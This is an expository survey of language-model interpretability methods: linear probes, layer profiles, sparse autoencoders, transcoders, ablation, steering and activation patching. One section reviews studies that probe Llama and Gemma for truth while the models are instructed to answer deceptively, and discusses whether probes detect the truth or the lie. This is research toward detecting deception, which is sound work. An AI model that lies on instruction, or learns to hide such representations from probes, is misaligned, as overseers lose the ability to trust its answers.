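# Combining probes with sparse autoencoders and transcoders to locate and explain what a language model computes

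## What probes and sparse dictionaries each measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its output, using the network's internal computations as well as its behaviour. Much of this work on language models uses probes or sparse dictionaries. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activations to test whether they carry some property of the text, such as its sentiment or its truth. A sparse dictionary breaks the same activations, or the computation behind them, into thousands of units, only a few of which are active at a time, so that a person can inspect them one by one. Researchers use probes to find where a property they have already named appears in the model, whereas they have to name a dictionary's units after finding them. They are interested in combining the two methods because a probe doesn't explain how the property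 got there, and a dictionary gives little indication of which units matter for a given question.

### The residual stream

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers often a few thousand long. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

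Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrix multiplications are the block's neurons.

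Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLP blocks have added so far, which means that a researcher can ask how much of it came from one component, and can subtract that share. The formulas leave out normalisation, a rescaling that for any fixed input comes close to multiplying by a single number.

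### Directions, and why there can be more of them than dimensions

Reading a language model neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Single entries in the residual stream mean even less, because no step of the computation treats them one at a time. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would not change what the model computes. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector w whose product with the activation vector, w·h, is large when the text has a given property and small when it does not.

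We have reasons to expect models to represent properties as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neuron computes a weighted sum, so it responds more the better its input matches a template. The next layer can then pick up a property that lies along a direction in one step, while any other format would require extra layers. The best-known evidence is older than transformers. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

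Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make a stronger case in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Attention and the output layer both read the residual stream through matrices, and they prove that any property decoded this way must occupy the same subspace in every context. But the theorem covers only properties that a linear map can recover, so it cannot show that everything a model represents has this form. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output head instead of the usual matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. Under other random seeds the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, and the probe worked in exactly those runs. Linear readouts therefore seem to require linear structure, which is optional for other readouts. There are exceptions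 even in ordinary language models, such as days and months, which lie on a circle in a plane. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings", which seems about right.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the idea that networks use this extra room to represent more properties than they have dimensions. When one property is present, a reading along a neighbouring direction then picks up a faint false signal, called interference. Interference stays low as long as the properties are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present and so two rarely occur together.

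Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

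*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example that is directly relevant to probes. Two properties, each present with probability p, share a single number. The first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that treats positive values as the first property and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel. It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, or about 95% if p is one in twenty. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the properties are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on information that the network holds and that a slightly more complex decoder would recover.

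Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a model could represent two properties along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both properties, even though the two directions do not overlap.

### The linear probe

To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts with labels, run the model on them, record the activation h at a chosen layer and token position, and fit

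ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here ŷ is the predicted label, and W and b are the parameters to fit. For a choice between classes, g is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities; for a quantity, g is omitted. The model's own weights stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without changing what they measure.

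For a yes-or-no property, W is a single direction w, and a prompt's probe score is w·h, the dot product of the probe direction and the activation. Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. Because accuracy is measured over a whole dataset, a highly accurate probe may still give a weak score on the prompt a researcher wants to explain.

The probe measures how easily a linear model can read the property, not how much information is there. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Yet when Alain and Bengio put probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. They illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the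 danger in time. Repeating the measurement at every layer gives a layer profile, the usual way of using probes to locate a property.

A probe can read a property accurately even when the network has learned nothing. The same authors found that probe error in a small, untrained digit classifier dropped from 8% to 2% as the image passed through layers of random weights. An accurate probe also doesn't show that later layers use the property, which may be left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that the model uses that information.

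### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, store the activations from one place in the network, and train a second, much simpler network to rebuild each activation from itself. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has many more entries than h. Each entry is a feature. Its value is the feature's activation on that token, and the matching column of D is its decoder direction, the direction that the feature writes when it is active. Training minimises

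‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder columns, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column, without making the activations sparser. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token.

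After the dictionary is trained, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, such as "Arabic text". Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, so the number of features is not a count of what the model represents. Many of the features may also be inactive. Of 34 million features in one SAE for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million were live, as Shi and colleagues report. Which features an SAE learns also depends on the random weights it starts from. Two SAEs that start from different weights and train on the same activations often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues, although frequent and clear ones tend to reappear. A feature is best understood as a candidate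 for something the model represents, and the match still has to be tested.

An SAE describes an activation but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so the transcoder's features approximate the block's computation. This lets researchers trace how a feature in one layer raises or lowers a feature in a later one. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use CLTs to build attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a single prompt affect each other and a chosen target.

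### Who does what

| | Linear probe | SAE | Transcoder or CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need labels? | Yes, examples marked for the property | No, only activations | No, only the inputs and outputs of MLP blocks |
| Does it name a concept or find one? | It tests a concept that the researcher has named | It finds candidates, which somebody then has to name | It finds candidates, which somebody then has to name |
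| Does it give a place or a mechanism? | A place: a layer, a token position and a direction | The parts of an activation at one place | A mechanism, as far as the stand-in follows the model |
| Does it observe or intervene? | It observes, and supplies a direction for interventions | It observes, and supplies features for interventions | It observes a stand-in, and supplies a circuit that interventions can test |

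The row on naming explains much of the disagreement about whether SAEs are useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed published results and found that simple methods, including logistic regression on the activations, beat SAEs on tasks that fix the concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. SAEs did well when the task was to find the concept, such as which themes in a headline predict clicks. They attribute the poor results to information lost in the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which puts a classifier trained on it at a disadvantage. This supports combining the methods, using probes for concepts researchers already have in mind and dictionaries to find what underlies them.

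The last row matters more for judging how far to trust these claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest requires only that the feature can be extracted from the activations, while the highest requires an explanation that predicts the results of experiments not used to build it. A successful probe supports only the bottom two levels. An SAE is meant to reach the third, which requires recovering the feature's direction, and a transcoder the fourth, which requires replacing part of the model without changing what it does. Showing that the model uses a feature requires intervening on that feature.

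### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes something from the activations and measures what changes. To ablate a probe direction w, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from the model's activations, or by setting the feature to zero inside the dictionary. They then run the rest of the model and compare the result with the unablated run. They may compare outputs, often using the flip rate (the share of prompts on which the model's answer changes), or probe scores at a later layer.

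Shi and colleagues recount an example that shows why the step is necessary. Researchers searched for single neurons that detect French text and found them in models of very different sizes. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss, the measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The small effect is hard to interpret, because the larger model may not use the neuron or may hold the same information elsewhere. A large effect can also mislead, because the ablation may have removed something else that lay along the same direction.

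Steering adds instead of removing:

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The vector v may be a probe's weights, a feature's decoder direction, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as those a model refuses and those it answers. When Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a chatbot, it brought up the bridge even in answers to unrelated questions. Such a result shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it to produce that behaviour, because a large added vector may affect the output through pathways that ordinary text never activates.

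### From thermometers to circuits

Probing became established around 2016, when Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image models and other groups tested language models for grammar and word meaning. Sparse dictionaries date from 1990s work on how the visual cortex might encode images, but their wide use on language models began in 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), the latter on a one-layer transformer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits through MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and drew attribution graphs for the model. In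 August 2026, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues) combined the two methods by building attribution graphs that end at a probe score rather than at the model's next token.

The motivating case is a prompt in which a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". A graph that explains why the model chose "removed" may not show how the model recognised the toxicity. A toxicity probe may detect that recognition, but it cannot identify which features produced it.

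Locating a property with a probe might not tell researchers where to look for its mechanism, since a property can be easiest to read many layers after the model has computed it. Even if they find a mechanism, it might not explain the probe's result. The circuit might exist only in the dictionary that stands in for the model, and the probe might have been detecting something that tends to occur with the property instead of the property itself.

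## How probes locate a layer and a represented quantity

A layer profile can show where a property becomes readable. It can also help show which of several similar properties the activations carry, if there is a probe for each. Both conclusions depend heavily on the prompts.

### Building a layer profile

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) built layer profiles for true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used labelled prompts that differed in truth and little else. Most came from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", which they filled in truly or falsely. They also negated every statement, so a probe can't do well on the whole set just by detecting familiar pairs of words. For example, "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan" is false even though Tokyo and Japan belong together.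 Each model had to answer "True" or "False" after being instructed to be truthful, instructed to be deceptive, or given a neutral instruction that did not mention honesty.

The next choice is the token position. Long and colleagues took the last token before the answer, where the model has already processed the whole statement. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages over all the tokens, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the practice of trying every combination of layer and position. The last token is convenient, but its vector also holds whatever the model has prepared for its answer, which can be hard to distinguish from the property being probed.

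They then ran the model on each prompt, saved the residual stream at every layer, and trained a separate probe for each layer and each instruction. They trained each probe on 5,000 examples with balanced labels, and used 1,000 more for validation and 5,000 for testing. The test topics did not appear in training, so memorising vocabulary would not help the probe. They plotted test accuracy against depth. Guessing gives 50% accuracy when labels are balanced; when they are not, the baseline is the share of the most common label.

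Besides logistic regression, they used a method called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which models an activation x as

x = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth lies along t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would mix t_G and t_P and could fail on negations. TTPD estimates the two directions separately and classifies with t_G alone.

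### Testing rival quantities

An accurate probe for one quantity may be detecting another that usually goes with it. If two yes-or-no quantities agree on 90% of the test prompts, a direction that tracks the second perfectly will be 90% accurate on the first, which would look like a good probe. Researchers therefore train a probe for each candidate quantity on the same activations. These probes can distinguish the candidates only if the data include prompts on which the candidates differ.

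Long and colleagues' probes predict the answer that the instruction calls for. Under the deceptive instruction, this is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for the instructed answer and a probe for the truth use the same direction with the sign reversed. High accuracy under all three instructions therefore can't show which of the two the model represents. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives the deceptive instruction and that later layers reverse the answer. A better test would be to train a probe on truthful prompts and apply it unchanged to deceptive ones. Its predictions should still follow the truth if it detects the truth, and should flip if it detects the instructed answer. The probe could also be detecting the answer that the model actually gives. Gemma often failed to lie when told to, answering correctly on 16% of the affirmative statements and 44%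 of the negated ones, so a battery of tests could separate the answer it gives from the truth and the instructed answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports probes for five targets at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. A probe for whether a question falls before or after the model's training cutoff was accurate from the early layers onward. A probe that separated refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the deepest layer, while one for whether the answer was correct peaked in the middle. These differences suggest that the probes do not all detect the same thing. On questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe beat the majority baseline, but most of this advantage disappeared against a baseline built from features of the prompt. On obscure questions, the uncertainty about the best layer covered nearly the whole network, so the peak does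 not identify a particular layer.

A probe may detect a quantity inside the model other than the one it was trained to find. A probe for grammatical sentences, for instance, might only detect that the model assigns them high probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a regression probe that uses the activations at the selected layer to predict the model's log-probability for the text so far, adjusted for length.

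A failed probe needs a control as well. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a negative result from probing for information about actions that a model did not choose. Follow-up probes decoded the model's choice almost perfectly (0.97 to 1.00) and the gap between the rewards fairly well (about 0.93), but they did poorly at decoding which arbitrary label belonged to an action, even the chosen one. The original probe might therefore have failed because labels are hard to decode, so its failure is weak evidence that the model does not look ahead.

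### Peak accuracy and steepest rise

Suppose the probes in a five-layer model have accuracies of 0.52, 0.55, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90, from the first layer to the last. A researcher who goes by peak accuracy would study layer 4 or 5, while one who goes by the steepest rise would study layer 3, where accuracy increases by 0.33.

The steepest rise is usually the better guide to where the model computed the property, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. If h₃ is the activation after layer 3, and layers 4 and 5 add Δ₄ and Δ₅, then for a probe direction w

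w·h₅ = w·h₃ + w·Δ₄ + w·Δ₅

If the later layers add nothing along w, the last two terms are zero and the probe from layer 3 gives the same score at layer 5. A search for the mechanism in layers 4 and 5 would then find only the mechanism's output. The extra 0.02 at layer 4 might be a real refinement or noise, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.014 with 500 test prompts. Researchers can check with conditional probing, which measures only the information that a layer adds to a baseline such as the first layer (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026).

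For this reason, Palit and colleagues choose the layer where their curve rises most steeply, which they call the "belief point". Their curve shows the average probe score on positive examples rather than accuracy, and the two can differ. Doubling every activation would double the score, but it would not change the accuracy of a probe that classifies by whether the score is positive. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* also reports an onset layer, the first at which accuracy reaches 0.6, which is also layer 3 in the example above.

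The steepest rise in probe accuracy can still be misleading, because it marks where a property becomes linearly readable, and the model may have computed the property earlier in another form. Saurez and colleagues' division experiment showed that a network can hold an answer that a linear probe mostly misses. A layer that merely converted such an answer into a direction would produce the same rise as a layer that computed it. For someone who only wants an accurate detector, peak accuracy is the right criterion.

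Long and colleagues report that accuracy peaks around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Their figures for the TTPD probe on Gemma, in per cent, show that layer 21 is nearer the start of a plateau:

| Layer | Truthful instruction | Neutral instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| 18 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 19 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 69.1 |
| 20 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 76.5 |
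| 21 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| 24 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| 26 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

Accuracy never exceeds 54% in the first 14 layers. Under the truthful and neutral instructions, it rises most steeply at layer 19 and peaks at layer 26. Under the deceptive instruction, those layers are 21 and 24. With logistic regression, the peaks are at layer 29 for the truthful and neutral instructions and layer 21 for the deceptive one, but the standard deviations are four to six points, so the exact peak layers mean little. The peak also depends on the test data. In Llama, it moved from layer 14 to layer 16 when Long and colleagues tested on "and" and "or" statements and on less uniform factual claims.

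In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ablated the sparse features behind a truth probe at layer 20 of the same Gemma model. They chose that layer because it was next to the reported peak and already had a matching SAE. In Long and colleagues' results, probe performance under the deceptive instruction is still rising at layer 20, where it is nearly eight points lower than at layer 21. The choice probably did little harm, since Tiwari and colleagues' probe at layer 20 reached an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But sparse dictionaries take effort to train, so researchers often study layers that already have one, and findings can accumulate at a layer for reasons unrelated to the property being studied.

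Rules of thumb about which layer to probe are not much help. A common one is to use a middle layer, on the theory that early layers process the input and late layers prepare the output. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) probes six models for whether a task needs a tool. The middle layer had a higher AUROC than the last layer in four models and a lower one in two, and a probe on all the layers together outperformed both in all six. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the last layer was never the best for detecting social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT, but that layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, probably because the evidence of bias was in particular words.

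The best layer can be hard to identify even on one dataset. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, probe AUROC peaked at 0.726 at layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, but the uncertainty interval (0.708 to 0.745) overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. A measure of how much information a probe can use peaked at layer 28. Choosing the layer with the highest of many noisy accuracies also inflates the reported accuracy. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on some parts of the data and testing on another, and estimates the inflation at only 0.001 to 0.019. Uncertainty about the layer therefore seems a bigger problem than the inflated score.

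### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

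A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was higher at the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to read there.

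A weakness of control tasks is that activations containing a word's identity also contain everything needed to look up its random label, so success on the control task is not entirely due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels. The probe ranked worst by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

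Controls seem more useful when they are designed around the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

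### Probes that detect the format of a task

The labels can also be confounded with the source of the prompts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for each type of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive, ARC-Challenge for inductive, and αNLI for abductive (choosing the best explanation). They then trained probes to predict the type of reasoning from the activations at the last input token. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40.

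However, each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so a probe for the type of reasoning and a probe for the benchmark had the same labels under different names. The benchmark probe also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI offers two answer options while the others offer four. The number of options does not fully explain the score, since a probe on the two four-option benchmarks was still nearly perfect.

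Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. This drop does not establish their conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format. Removing the effect of the benchmark subtracts roughly the average activation for each benchmark, and so for each type of reasoning. That leaves almost no difference between the types for a linear probe to detect, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model represented the three types separately. They acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and leave a version that does not remove the effect of the benchmark to future work.

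Their other evidence is suggestive but weak. The model's written reasoning matched the expected type in 42.5% of cases, judged by its similarity to short descriptions of each type. They also steered the model from one type towards another on up to 15 questions that it had answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% when steering in random directions (p = 0.286). With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy on this kind of dataset is no evidence for separate modes of reasoning. To test for them, researchers would need questions that require different types of reasoning but share a format, perhaps from a single benchmark.

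A precaution that takes less work is to train a classifier on the text alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* does this for its hardest moral dataset, where a probe has to beat a classifier based on word frequencies by at least ten percentage points. A layer profile is also useless when the prompts are too easy to tell apart. On one set of sentence pairs in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, AUROC was about 1 at every depth.

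### Why the weights are less reliable than the accuracy

Even when a probe detects the right property, its weights may give only one of many directions that separate the same examples, because activations have thousands of dimensions, many of them correlated. Which direction the probe learns can depend on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers use to prevent overfitting.

Tiwari and colleagues trained the logistic-regression version of the Gemma truth probe with no regularisation and at three strengths of regularisation, and listed the 30 SAE features with the largest weights in each case. They compared the lists by Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

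| Regularisation | Jaccard index with the unregularised probe | Features in common, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (C = 1) | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium (C = 0.1) | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong (C = 0.01) | 0.07 | 4 |

Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, so changing a setting that barely affects accuracy can replace almost all the features the probe seems to rely on. Tiwari and colleagues instead used TTPD, which has no such setting, so its direction is reproducible but may not be the one the model uses. For anyone who plans to explain a probe with sparse features, dependence on an arbitrary setting is a more serious problem than an uncertain peak, because it changes what they have to explain.

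### From readable to used

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. They train a linear probe, project out the directions it uses, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they separately remove the same number of random directions, because removing any directions can make predictions worse.

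They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. Here the input included the words to predict, so BERT started at about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | BERT's accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
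| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT depends on part of speech at this point. A probe can also detect the start of a phrase well above the baseline, but removing that information does not harm the model. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed the model.

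The layers where probes read a property most accurately can also differ from the layers where removing it does the most damage, which matters more for locating a mechanism. When the word to predict was hidden, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher who chose layers by probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

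Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can read, and it may remove correlated properties along with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for this second problem by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining the layers after the removal. For part of speech, this restored BERT's accuracy, so the loss of that property could account for the damage. Later layers can also recover some of the information removed earlier.

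Activation patching locates a mechanism without a probe. Researchers run the model on two prompts that call for different answers, such as a true and a false statement about the same city. They copy the activation at one layer and position from the first run into the second, then measure how much the output shifts towards the first run's answer. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts affects the output.

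A probe can flag information that the model never uses, and can overlook information in a nonlinear form. Patching copies the whole activation in whatever form the model uses, so it avoids both problems but can't isolate which differences between the two prompts mattered. Near the end of the network, copying the last token's activation transfers the answer almost by definition, which reveals little about how the model reached it. A probe can also detect properties that the model represents but doesn't express, such as the toxicity of a message that it goes on to call "removed". Patching misses these if researchers measure only the output.

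*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on similar problems in neuroscience to distinguish between information that an observer can decode from a system and information that the system itself uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. The paper therefore recommends selectively changing the decoded information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

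Hu and colleagues add that a successful intervention shows that a component matters, but not what it does. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components sometimes compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Patching results also depend on how researchers construct the second prompt and measure the effect. Hu and colleagues propose stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave the same.

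## Sparse autoencoder features as the inputs of a probe

An ordinary linear probe is a direction with thousands of entries, and a person can't tell from them what the probe responds to. Comparing the direction with SAE features afterwards helps only a little, since Tiwari and colleagues found that the closest features change with the regularisation. Researchers can instead train the probe on the features themselves. The result, called a sparse probe, has a short list of inputs that a person can look up. Researchers hoped that sparse probes would also be more accurate than dense probes (ones trained on the whole activation) when the training data were poor, but mostly they haven't been.

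### Building a sparse probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, run the model on labelled prompts, take the activation at the last token and pass it through the SAE's encoder. Each prompt then has one number per feature, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. For each feature i, they calculate how far its average activation differs between the two classes:

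sᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ zᵢ (positive prompts) − (1/n₀) Σ zᵢ (negative prompts) |

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation on a prompt, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative prompts. They keep the k features with the largest sᵢ and fit a logistic regression on those alone:

p = σ(b + Σ βᵢzᵢ)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ Σ |βᵢ|, an L1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

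Suppose a researcher wants to detect harassment. An "insults" feature averages 2.0 on harassing messages and 0.2 on others, a difference of 1.8. A "second person" feature averages 1.5 and 1.1, a difference of 0.4, and a "full stop" feature averages 3.0 and 2.9, a difference of 0.1. With k = 2, the probe keeps the two features with the largest differences, "insults" and "second person". Its score for a message is a sum of terms βᵢzᵢ, so when a message scores above the threshold, the researcher can see how much each feature contributed.

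The selection step compares the size of activations one feature at a time, so it can miss rare but informative features. A feature that is active on 2% of harassing messages and no others is a perfect sign of harassment when active, but its average activation barely differs between harassing and other messages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead selects features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is active reduces uncertainty about the label. Neither method handles duplicates well. If two features are active on the same prompts, the penalty may keep either one, so a feature's absence from the final list doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

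### Why sparse probes were expected to help

With fewer training examples than dimensions, a dense probe can usually fit the labels perfectly in many ways, most of which fail on new data. A probe with 16 inputs has much less freedom to do this, and it should also be less able to fit incorrect labels. If SAE features match the concepts the model uses, a few of them should capture the property and leave out incidental cues, so the probe should keep working when the prompts change.

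Superposition gives another reason to probe SAE features. In Shi and colleagues' example, two properties share one number, h, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately far outperforms the best linear one. An SAE encoder with the two features ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) makes this separation. So although encoding can't add information, it can make information easier for a linear probe to read. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a related failure of dense probes. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear classifier can fit familiar combinations of concepts and still fail on new ones. SAEs also fail on new combinations, and the paper explores better sparse coding as a remedy.

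There were also reasons to doubt that SAE features would help a probe. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so encoding them loses some information. The selection step also searches up to a million features, so with only a handful of labels, some features may separate the classes by chance.

### The test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. They probed Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where the dense methods did best, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The number of features in the SAE (about 16,000, 131,000 or a million) made little difference. Probes were better when the SAE allowed more active features per token and when k was larger. They settled on k = 16 for probes that are easy to read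 and k = 128 for accuracy.

The researchers tested what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five existing methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they chose whichever of the five had the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. If they had instead trained probes on many SAEs and reported whichever scored best on the test data, luck would have favoured the SAEs.

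With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding another method to choose from can lower test performance because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance.

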